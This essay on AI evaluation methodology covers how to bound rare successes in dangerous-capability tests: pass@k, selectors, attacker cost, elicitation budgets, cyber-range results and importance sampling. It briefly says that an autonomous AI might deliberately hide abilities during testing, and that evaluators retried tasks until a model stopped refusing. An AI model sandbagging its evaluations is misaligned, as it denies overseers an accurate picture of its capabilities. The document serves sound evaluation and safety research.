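### Recognising the attempt that worked

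Pass@k counts a success even if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. In best-of-n, a selector chooses one of n candidates to use. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is the result of best-of-k with a perfect selector that has the grading criteria in advance.

Codex-S, an early OpenAI programming model, solved 37.7% of the test problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one attempt passed the grading tests on 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers submitted only the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore treats producing a good candidate and identifying it as separate resources. More sampling supplies good candidates, but identifying them requires other information, such as the result of running a program or checking a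 proof.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for best-of-n with an imperfect selector. In a simple case, the selector accepts every correct candidate and a share f of the wrong ones, then submits one accepted candidate at random. The chance of accepting any given candidate is $s = p + (1-p)f$, and the chance of submitting a correct one is

$$\frac{p}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^n\right)$$

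The part in brackets is the chance that the selector accepts at least one candidate. p/s is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and the chance of success can't rise above it however many candidates there are. The table shows the effect for a task with a 1% success rate.

| Wrong candidates accepted | Success with 100 candidates | Limit with unlimited candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% |
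| 0.1% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 44% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% | 9% |

Rarer successes require a better selector. In the earlier grading example, a 0.1% success rate with 1% of failures wrongly passed would lower the limit from 50% to 9%.

Real selectors often make more errors than this. In data that Iyengar analyses, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, answered 98% of a set of mathematics problems correctly at least once when given enough attempts. Voting, which selects the most common answer, solved only about 43%. It is particularly unsuited to rare successes because a correct answer that appears in 1% of attempts will usually lose to a more common mistake. AI models used as judges have a similar weakness. On another set of mathematics problems, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers.

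A better model can also make a fixed check less reliable. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming problems that had both a basic set of tests and a more thorough one. The basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weakest model, Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from GPT-4o.

A pass that comes only after many attempts is also more likely to be false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted an answer. Human experts who examined a sample of the accepted answers rejected 28% of those that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. Two AI judges checking the last group rejected only 24% and 13%. An attacker who wants to use a rare success therefore needs to verify it as much as evaluators do.

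In some joint tasks, it is easy to tell whether an attempt has worked. Someone trying to break into a computer system can see whether they have gained access, so pass@k is close to the right measure if repeated attempts have no other downside. But when a model writes a plan for laboratory work, somebody has to carry out the plan to learn whether it works. A hundred plans may include a good one, but a person with time to try only one has to choose among them first, which is the situation best-of-n measures.

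In some concurrent tasks, the attacker can check only partly whether an attempt succeeded. For example, an attacker trying to move through a network unnoticed can see how far they have got but may not know whether a defender has noticed them, so they could mistake a failed attempt for a success.

Even a poor selector helps an attacker who can try more than one candidate. With a 1% success rate and a selector that accepts every correct candidate and 10% of wrong ones, about 11 of every 100 candidates remain, including one correct one on average. The attacker still doesn't know which one is correct, but trying all 11 takes far less work than trying all 100. The useful figure for a risk assessment is therefore how many real attempts the attacker can make after selection.

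### When failed attempts have consequences

Pass@k assumes that failed attempts are harmless to the person making them. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, describes when this assumption is realistic. Some attackers can choose among many targets, and a failed attack often leaves the target unchanged and open to another try. The attack may also be hard to trace. In other cases, a failure alerts the defenders, who strengthen the system or close the route for good.

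The effect is large even if each failure carries only a moderate risk of ending the opportunity. Suppose that risk is d. An attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or the opportunity ends has an overall chance of success of

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}$$

An attacker who succeeds on 1% of attempts and has a 10% risk of being shut out after each failure eventually succeeds about 9% of the time. If that risk is 1%, the attacker eventually succeeds about half the time, and if every failure ends the opportunity, only 1% of the time. The selector table shows the same limits because a false acceptance also ends the search without a success.

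A low success rate per attempt can be reassuring when the target is a single well-defended system, so evaluators need to know how well the system is defended before applying pass@k. Defences that end an attack on one target do much less to stop an attacker who doesn't care which target they breach. If a first attempt on each target independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 targets once each has a 63% chance of breaching at least one.

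The formulas also assume that each attempt starts from scratch. Attempts can succeed much more often if they keep earlier progress, as the comparison of full reset with full retention showed, or if they use what was learned from earlier failures.

### Forecasting beyond the runs collected

Developers may want to know what happens over thousands or millions of attempts when they can run only a few dozen per task. For a single task with a fixed success rate, n failures put an upper bound on the chance of at least one success in any number of future attempts, but that bound soon approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Researchers have tried to improve on this bound by using results from many tasks at once.

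Such a forecast has to allow for differences between tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the mathematics problems in Iyengar's data correctly 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that success rate, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems and solved many of the others easily.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the pattern such differences produce. On any one task, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail shrinks exponentially with $k$, since each further attempt multiplies it by $1-p$. Averaged over a set of tasks, this chance often shrinks much more slowly, following a power law: it is roughly proportional to $k^{-b}$ for some constant $b$.

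The slow decline comes from tasks with very low success rates, which remain unsolved long after the easier ones are solved. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, for example, the average chance that all k attempts fail is $1/(k+1)$. After 100 attempts, that is still about 1%, while a task with a 50% success rate would almost certainly have been solved. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law appears when the number of tasks with success rates near zero also follows a power law and, under mild conditions, only then.

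One exception in real data fits this explanation. Researchers who repeatedly tried to get AI models to answer harmful prompts found power laws for several models, but their attempts on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law would predict. That model answered every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the average down.

The simplest way to forecast pass@k at large k is to fit a power law to pass@k at small k and extend the line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise this method because it treats estimates at different k as equally precise and as independent, even though they come from the same runs. A power law may also hold only at k larger than any in the data. In their tests, the fitted lines often gave predicted success rates above 100%.

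Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta-binomial model, the kind that Kaur prefers for clustered runs, to the number of successes on each task. They also make more attempts on hard tasks by always choosing one with the fewest successes so far for the next attempt. With budgets of roughly one to 100 attempts per task, this gave better forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts than the earlier methods. They could check the forecasts because the data contained 10,000 attempts per task. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, similarly pools information across tasks when there are few runs for each.

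These methods offer little help with a joint task that has never succeeded. A test with only one or two environments is too small to show how success rates vary across tasks. If every run on every task fails, the best-fitting beta distribution puts all the success rates at essentially zero, so the forecast is zero for any number of attempts. That forecast would be much less conservative than the exact bound from the same record. Kazdan and colleagues also note that even 10,000 attempts per task are too few to measure rates below about one in 10,000, and that AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts than were tested.

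In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (September 2026), Singh and Singh prove that n runs on each task do not generally determine pass@k for k above n, even with an unlimited number of tasks.

Suppose a model attempts each task once and succeeds on 1% of them. Every task might have a 1% success rate, or the model might always solve one task in a hundred and never solve the rest. One run per task can't distinguish these two cases. With 100 attempts at each task, the model would solve about 63% of the tasks at least once in the first case and still only 1% in the second. A second run on each task would help to distinguish them, but other pairs of cases would give the same results with two runs per task and different results with more.

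With n runs per task, we can estimate the average across tasks of p, of p², and so on up to $p^n$. Pass@k depends on all the averages up to $p^k$, so when k is larger than n, some of them are missing. Adding tasks makes the known averages more precise, but only more runs per task can supply the missing ones. This qualifies the earlier advice to add tasks instead of repeating them, which was about the success rate of a single attempt.

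Singh and Singh measured the gap using public data with 10,000 attempts per task. They calculated what one could conclude from 16 runs per task about the results of 1,000 attempts, given an unlimited number of tasks.

| Model and tasks | Possible chance that all 1,000 attempts fail | Ratio of highest to lowest | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, competition mathematics | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 | 3.1% |
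| Llama-3-8B, competition mathematics | 0.09% to 16.8% | 183 | 6.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, school mathematics | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, competitive programming | 50% to 78% | 1.5 | 71% |

The ratios compare chances of failure, but for a dangerous task the chance of success matters more. In the first row, the ratio is above 2,600, yet success is at least 92% likely at both extremes, so an evaluator would reach the same conclusion from either. The last row has the smallest ratio but is more troubling for a safety decision, because the chance of success could be anywhere from 22% to 50%.

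The estimate from the programming data also depends on how zeros are treated. The model failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 tasks. If its true success rate on those tasks were zero, it would solve about 29% of all the tasks within 1,000 attempts. Applying the Jeffreys prior to each task raises this to about 32%.

With 64 runs per task, the possible range became very narrow for all four sets, but the beta forecast could still be wrong. For school mathematics, it put the chance of failing 1,000 times in a row at 0.001%, at least 85 times too low by Singh and Singh's calculation. Nearly all the remaining chance of failure came from one problem that the model solved 13 times in 10,000, while it solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve doesn't account for an isolated case like that. Such forecasts can still be useful, but evaluators should present them as depending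 on the assumed curve, alongside the range that the runs allow without that assumption.

Singh and Singh also give an exact bound that doesn't assume a curve. If evaluators draw ten tasks at random from a category and all ten runs on each task fail, a one-sided version of the bound limits the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at a new task from that category to at most 95%. The limit would be the same after 100 failures on a single task. No correction for clustering is needed when k is at least the number of runs per task, because the more the tasks differ, the less an attacker gains from repeated attempts at one of them.

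### The expected cost of a success

The number of attempts an attacker can make often depends on money. Irregular proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. This equals the average cost of a run divided by the observed success rate. Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Expected cost per success |
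|---|---|---|---|
| Misused encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat challenges like these as practically solved, because many attackers could afford the cost. The argument is persuasive when attempts are cheap to repeat and go unpunished. A reader could not tell from a success rate of 1.7% alone that many attackers could afford to succeed.

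The expected cost is an average, so an attacker may need to spend more. At a success rate of 1.7%, an attacker who spends $224 still has about a 37% chance of no success. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, they would need to spend up to about $670 on the first challenge and $2,850 on the second.

The estimates are also uncertain when they rest on few successes, and Irregular doesn't give the number of runs. If the 4.16% came from one success in 24 runs, the exact confidence limits on the success rate would be 0.2% and 18%. The expected cost could then range from about $220 to $18,800.

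The cost per success also depends on when the evaluators stop a run. Successful runs on the second challenge cost $7.15 on average, while many failed runs continued to the step limit. If every successful run finished within $15, an attacker who stopped all runs at $15 would pay at most about $360 per success. Choosing between more runs and longer runs is part of elicitation.

Irregular lists several other limits. A skilled attacker may have better tools and lower costs than the evaluators, and an unskilled one may have higher costs. Prices also fall, so a challenge that costs $500 to solve now might cost $50 in a year. Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside the price so that readers can update it. Active defences on live systems would change both the success rate and the cost. If a failure alerts the target, the chance of succeeding within a few attempts matters more than the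 price.

After zero successes, the expected cost per success is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by zero. Irregular treats a zero as a likely sign of a real limit on the model's capability, but a zero can also result from too few runs. In Irregular's first example, the success rate is 1.7%. At that rate, forty runs would all fail about half the time, so a report could easily have listed the challenge as unsolved, even though Irregular considers it practically solved.

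Irregular recommends saying how much the evaluators spent before stopping, including the cost of tools and human help, because failure after $10,000 of attempts means more than failure after $2. It adds in a note that evaluators could calculate a confidence interval. If every run fails, the rule of three gives a 95% lower bound on the expected cost per success of about a third of the total spent, or about $3,300 after $10,000 of failed runs.

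The bound on pass@k can also be stated in money. If attackers and evaluators pay the same price per run, k/n is the attacker's budget divided by the evaluators' spending. If evaluators spend $10,000 without a success, an attacker with $1,000 could still have up to a 26% chance of succeeding. If the price of a run then fell by 90%, the same $1,000 would buy ten times as many attempts, and the upper bound would rise to 95%. To lower the bound to 1% at equal prices, evaluators would have to spend about 300 times the attacker's budget without a success.

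A useful report of zero successes therefore includes the number of runs, the cost and token use of each, the limit at which evaluators stopped the runs, and the upper bound on the chance of success for a stated number of attempts or budget. It also covers whether an attacker could recognise a success and what they would lose if an attempt failed. With those details, a reader who expects a richer attacker or cheaper models can recalculate the bound.

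## How does elicitation effort change what a zero means?

Every bound so far applies to the success rate under one set-up, but an attacker can use a different one. More runs of the same kind tighten the bound without showing what a different prompt, tool or budget would do. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time with one agent program and would succeed 40% of the time with a better one. If 100 runs with the first program all fail, the 3% bound is correct for that program but doesn't help predict the success rate with the better one.

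### What evaluators can change

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main elicitation techniques. Evaluators can write prompts that encourage the model to plan, give it tools such as a command line, or generate several answers and keep the best. They can build agent software that guides the model from step to step, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. They can also give the model a larger computing budget or fine-tune it, which means training it further for the task. According to the post, research has found that elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would.

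Agent software can greatly increase a model's success rate. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a 2024 benchmark result in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. The paper says that with new agent software, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several. An upper bound on the success rate calculated from the original tests would have been far too low for anyone using the new software.

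*ClawsBench* (2026) tested six models on office work in simulated workspaces. Without added guidance about their environment, the agents gave up quickly, and 39% to 65% of runs ended within three steps. The paper attributes this to a lack of information rather than a lack of capability. With full guidance, the five best models completed 53% to 63% of tasks, and the guidance affected the results much more than the choice among those five models did.

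Agent software also affects how much a given result costs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations. Two evaluators who report the same token limit may therefore have put in very different amounts of effort.

The most systematic measurements concern token budgets and repeated submissions. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They raised the token limits, let models submit answers many times in one run, and compared runs with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct. They deliberately kept these methods simple, so the gains are a lower limit on what elicitation could add.

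Their methods did not include fine-tuning. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that evaluators may be able to fine-tune a model, or use a version without safety training, when attackers can't. Evaluators lose this advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or someone steals them.

### Two hundred million tokens, spent three ways

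Evaluators with a fixed budget must choose between many short runs and a few long ones. The table shows the upper bound they could put on the success rate with 200 million tokens if every run failed.

| Token limit per run | Failed runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 100 | 3% |
| 10 million | 20 | 14% |
| 50 million | 4 | 53% |

An upper bound on the success rate applies only to the set-up tested, and the tightest bound can come from the weakest set-up. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports that no model completed the network "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. If evaluators gave each of 100 runs on that network 2 million tokens, all would fail, however well the model might do with more. Another 1,000 runs of that length would lower the bound to 0.3% but would not show how often the model would succeed with 50 million tokens.

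Four long runs test the more important set-up, but they are too few to rule out much. A model with a 30% success rate at 50 million tokens would fail all four about a quarter of the time.

One advantage of long runs is that they can also show how an agent would have done with a lower limit. If a run with a limit of 50 million tokens succeeds after 35 million, it would have failed with a limit of 20 million, provided the agent would have behaved the same way. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, warns that one long run can replace separate shorter runs only when the agent's behaviour depends on what has already happened and not on what it expects. Someone who expects to have a week for a job will plan it differently from someone who expects a day. METR recommends telling agents their budget and how their work will be scored.

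Evaluators can sometimes afford many long runs, rather than having to choose between number and length. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the price of a 100-million-token run on its simulated networks as about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, 100 failed runs of that length would cost about $8,500 with Opus and $119 with DeepSeek. A government institute or a large developer could afford this for at least one task, though these figures exclude staff and the cost of running the environment.

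### What larger budgets revealed

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published a study of how models perform when evaluators raise their usual limits. Each ran some of its private cyber tests on models released through November 2025, with limits of 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The software condensed a model's earlier work so that the model could continue beyond the length of text it can read at once. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a zero on each of those tasks.

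AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the average success rate. The newer models gained more from large budgets than the older ones did. To illustrate why budgets matter, the post also describes a hypothetical model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million.

The 8% figure is approximate. AISI says its samples were large enough to show the effect of budget but too small to estimate success rates precisely. If a model solved a task only once, after 12 million tokens, more attempts might have produced a solution in under 10 million. Late solutions therefore show that a low token limit can hide a capability, but not that shorter runs could never succeed.

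Joint tasks are especially likely to exceed a low token limit because they tend to be long. AISI compared the time people need for 289 software and cyber tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. The tokens needed rose almost in proportion to human time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one, though individual tasks varied a good deal. A fixed limit therefore tends to cut off the longest tasks first. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time from about two hours of human work to about 14 hours.

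Outside computer security, the benefit of a larger budget varied widely. McFadyen and colleagues compared the limits evaluators typically use with higher limits of their own.

| Benchmark | Typical limit | Higher limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
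| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gain on TerminalBench came from a small increase in the limit, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. HealthBench is a better example of a real plateau, since raising the limit more than 600-fold made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is less certain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack.

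Smaller experiments also provide evidence of diminishing returns. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 37.8% of competition mathematics problems correctly with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 53.8% with 8,000. The first 2,000 extra tokens added 8.7 percentage points, but the last 2,000 added only 3.6. These budgets are thousands of times smaller than AISI's, so the same pattern may not hold for agents that use tools.

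Letting a model submit more than once improved results on all five of McFadyen and colleagues' benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it was not. An attacker who can see whether an attack has worked gets the same kind of feedback, so a test that allows only one submission may understate the danger.

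A person who can't recognise a correct answer would miss some of that gain. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any submission was correct, even when the model had no feedback. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The same problem of selecting the correct answer separates best-of-n from pass@k.

### Two checkpoints on two simulated networks

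AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The early one completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and never completed "Cooling Tower". The newer one completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. AISI attributes the improvement to the newer checkpoint, though it is easy to mistake for the effect of better elicitation.

AISI gives 100 million tokens as the upper limit in both reports, so there is no sign that a larger budget explains the difference. AISI doesn't say in its posts whether the prompts and agent software stayed the same. Running both checkpoints under one set-up would isolate the effect of the model, and running one checkpoint under two set-ups would isolate the effect of elicitation.

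A bigger token budget might also have helped the early checkpoint. AISI reported that the checkpoint's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens and expected further gains beyond that. The early "Cooling Tower" result is therefore a zero at that budget, and it is unknown whether more tokens would have changed it. In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis, the newer checkpoint's average progress on "The Last Ones" levelled off within the same limit, close to full completion.

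The counts are also too small to show much by themselves. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37 for three successes in ten against six in ten, so the results on "The Last Ones" could easily differ by chance. For "Cooling Tower", AISI's first post doesn't state the number of attempts, and without it nobody can calculate a bound on the success rate or test the difference. If the early checkpoint's success rate was already 30%, there was a 17% chance that five attempts would all fail and a 3% chance that ten would.

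For a while, no model had completed "Cooling Tower", as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that spring. A zero shared by many models may not reflect a general barrier, because the models may all have run with the same token limit and agent software. The next checkpoint may be better in any case.

Evaluators need to repeat the test on each new checkpoint if the model has changed, but if their elicitation was too weak, repeating the old test would only reproduce the mistake.

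### Why eliciting each skill separately may not be enough

Even if evaluators put a lot of effort into drawing out each capability, the combination may not follow. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time on separate network-attack tasks and 85% of the time on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 27% of the time on multi-stage scenarios. The newer GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on both sets of separate tasks and 59% on the scenarios. Neither model did better than about 52% on tasks that required avoiding detection.

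These figures show that a model can be near the maximum on several separate skills and still have much room to improve on the whole operation. Evaluators therefore can't use high scores on the parts to judge whether they have elicited the combination. The figures can't show whether the skills interact, because the scenarios are different tasks.

One reason is that a joint run must complete every stage within a single token limit. Suppose each of two stages takes 20 million tokens and the limit is 30 million per run. The model would pass either stage in a separate test, but every joint run would hit the limit before finishing. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens each, a small fraction of what any model has needed for "The Last Ones".

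Long tasks may also need different help from short ones. An agent that works for hours has to keep notes, return to earlier ideas and recover from mistakes. Evaluators who develop their agent software on short tasks may never find out that it does these things badly. When GLM-5.2 attempted "The Last Ones", it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says such a record can't show whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Better planning software would help only in the second case.

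Prompts can also work against each other. An instruction to move quickly might help an agent get through a network but make it careless about alarms. Jadhav and colleagues found a mild example in programming tests, where some combinations of instructions did more damage than expected from their separate effects.

Failing a test of a single skill doesn't rule out success at the combination either. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that a model with partial competence might learn what it is missing from material it encounters during the task. An agent may also find a route that avoids the skill. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with AISI to test the Chinese model Kimi K3. On 41 tasks about exploiting flaws in browser software, the model never gained the ability to run any code it chose, which was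 the most serious outcome, but it completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts.

Improvements also compound along a chained task. In the earlier 32-step example, raising the success rate at each step from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the odds of success at each step but multiplies the odds of completing all 32 steps by nearly seven. An evaluator who measured the improvement on separate steps would greatly underestimate its effect on the whole task.

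This is a good reason to develop the set-up on the joint task itself. When no run succeeds, evaluators can compare set-ups by how far the runs get, choose the best one, and then do fresh runs for the final count.

Suppose testers instead try 20 set-ups five times each, and all 100 runs fail. The 3% bound then applies only to the average success rate across the 20 set-ups. Any one of them could have a success rate as high as 45%, because it was tried only five times, and an attacker who found that set-up would keep using it.

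### Measuring success against effort

Evaluators can avoid relying on one arbitrary limit by treating effort as something to vary and measure. METR describes a model's performance as a function of expenditure, which could be tokens, time or money, and says the total should include costs such as running experiments. For a task that a run either completes or doesn't, McFadyen and colleagues' success curve is

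$$S(t) = \frac{\text{number of runs that have succeeded by } t \text{ tokens}}{\text{total number of runs}}$$

If three of ten runs succeed, after 35, 60 and 90 million tokens, the curve of measured success rate against tokens is zero up to 35 million and then rises in steps to 30%. Each point on the curve has its own uncertainty. At 50 million tokens, one run in ten has succeeded, so the true success rate there could be anywhere from 0.5% to 39%.

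Researchers usually plot such a curve to see whether performance has stopped improving. McFadyen and colleagues take the gain between half the token limit and the full limit, convert it to a gain per tenfold increase in tokens, and call the remaining growth weak if it is below one percentage point. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens, so even those results are lower bounds.

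This check fails when nothing has succeeded, because a curve that stays at zero always appears to have levelled off. Completions of "The Last Ones" would have looked that way at every budget below 30 million tokens.

Partial progress is more informative than the zero alone. If the average number of completed steps is still rising when the runs stop, the zero may be due to the token limit. If the average stays flat across a large range of token budgets, more tokens are less likely to help, although a new tool might still get the agent past the step that blocks it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's progress on "The Last Ones" levelled off at a low number of steps, which McFadyen and colleagues interpret as a probable limit on its capability.

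AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point at which more compute no longer helps a model complete harder tasks. These budgets would need regular revision, because a limit that was generous for last year's model may be too low for this year's. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, finds that the largest compute budget models can use productively has grown over time.

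Software can help decide where extra runs are worthwhile. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise or stable enough. An unbroken series of failures can look stable after very few runs, so for rare successes it would be safer to base the stopping rule on the upper bound of the success rate.

Readers also need to know how much effort evaluators put into elicitation. AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. For a joint zero, it would help to add how many set-ups they tried, how long staff worked on them, whether they fine-tuned the model and how they handled refusals. Some recent reports describe their elicitation well. AISI says it did no specific elicitation for the open-weight models it tested and probably underestimated them slightly. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused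 some tasks, AISI retried them until the model complied. CAISI says it tested the US models with their system-level safeguards turned off.

How much effort is enough depends on the attacker. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and access to computing power. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* says that a model's failure in a test can be reassuring about misuse if evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out the capability. Evaluators are plausibly better at this than amateurs, but it is much harder to show that they are better than a state. The paper argues that failure is less reassuring for AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might use abilities that no evaluator managed to draw out, or deliberately hide them during the test.

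### Allowing for effort that nobody has tried

Even a careful evaluation leaves better methods untested. A sensitivity analysis shows how much the conclusion would change if those methods worked. Evaluators assume that better elicitation would multiply the odds of success by some number m, then apply it to the upper bound u:

$$u_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{m\,u}{1 - u + m\,u}$$

Multiplying the odds rather than the success rate keeps the adjusted bound below 100%. With a bound of 3% and a multiplier of 10, the odds rise from 0.031 to 0.31, and the adjusted bound is about 24%.

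| Odds multiplied by | Starting bound 1% | Starting bound 3% | Starting bound 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 6% | 41% |
| 5 | 5% | 13% | 64% |
| 10 | 9% | 24% | 78% |
| 50 | 34% | 61% | 95% |

Repeated attempts make the difference larger. At a success rate of 3%, an attacker has a 26% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. At 24%, the chance is about 94%.

The multiplier is a guess, so the 24% figure looks as rigorous as an ordinary 95% bound but lacks its guarantee. It is a 95% bound only if better elicitation would multiply the odds by no more than ten, and no number of runs under the old set-up can confirm that.

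But using the 3% bound without a multiplier to judge what an attacker could achieve is also a guess. It assumes a multiplier of one, meaning that nobody will use a better prompt, better tools or a larger budget than the evaluators did. The history of AI testing makes this hard to believe. The table converts some of the results above into odds, using averages across models for the two benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues tested.

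| Change in elicitation | Success before | Success after | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent software for GPT-4 Turbo | 5% | 71% | 47 |
| Repeated submissions with feedback, Humanity's Last Exam | 24% | 50% | 3 |
| Four times as many reasoning tokens, DeepSeek model | 38% | 54% | 1.9 |
| Repeated submissions, FrontierMath | 58% | 65% | 1.3 |

The first case became well known because the improvement was so large, so it would be a poor guide to the typical gain. The others come from tasks that models could already do fairly often, and gains on a long chain could be larger because they compound across steps. These examples support a range of multipliers rather than a single value. On CAISI's capability scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, so using a multiplier of ten means assuming that elicitation could help as much as switching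 to a model rated 400 points higher.

Instead of choosing a multiplier for the odds of success, evaluators can calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a developer would add safeguards if the success rate might exceed 10%. Reaching 10% takes a multiplier of 3.6 from a 3% bound, or 11 from a 1% bound. The developer then has to argue that an attacker couldn't improve the odds by that much, and critics can challenge the argument with evidence from similar tasks. More failed runs make the argument easier to defend only by lowering the starting bound.

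The method fails if the tested set-up makes success impossible. With 2 million tokens per run on "The Last Ones", the true success rate would be essentially zero, and no finite multiplier would raise it to the three successes in ten that Mythos Preview achieved with 100 million. The adjusted bound might still be high enough to include that rate, but only because 100 failures can't rule out a small success rate, and more short runs would push the bound towards zero. Evaluators need at least some runs with enough budget and tools to finish the task before a multiplier is meaningful.

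## Can sampling be steered toward rare joint successes?

Better elicitation changes the success rate itself, but evaluators sometimes want to know the rate under a fixed set-up where successes are too rare to count. If a model completes a task once in 1,000 runs, there is about an 82% chance that 200 runs will all fail. Importance sampling gets more information from 200 runs by drawing them from an altered distribution in which success is more common, then correcting for the alteration. Splitting leaves the model unchanged and copies the partial runs that look most promising.

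### Correcting for an altered model

Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original model produces a particular run $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability that an altered version produces it. Let $S(y)$ be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The success rate is the total probability of all the successful runs, and multiplying and dividing by $Q(y)$ doesn't change it:

$$p = \sum_y P(y)\,S(y) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,S(y)$$

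The right-hand side is an average over runs of the altered model, in which a success counts as $P(y)/Q(y)$ instead of 1. This ratio is the run's weight, $w(y)$. Evaluators therefore draw n runs from the altered model and calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,S(y_i)$$

If the alteration makes a particular successful run ten times as likely, that run counts as a tenth of a success. The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every successful run that the original could.

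Suppose a task has two stages, which the original model passes 2% and 5% of the time, so its joint success rate is 0.1%. An altered version passes them 40% and 50% of the time, so about 40 of 200 runs succeed. Each success is given a weight of (2/40) × (5/50), or 0.005, to correct for the alteration. The estimate is then 40 × 0.005 / 200, or 0.1%, which matches the original model's rate.

The number of successes would typically vary by about 14% between sets of 200 runs, so the estimate has a standard error of 14% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need about 50,000 runs to be as precise.

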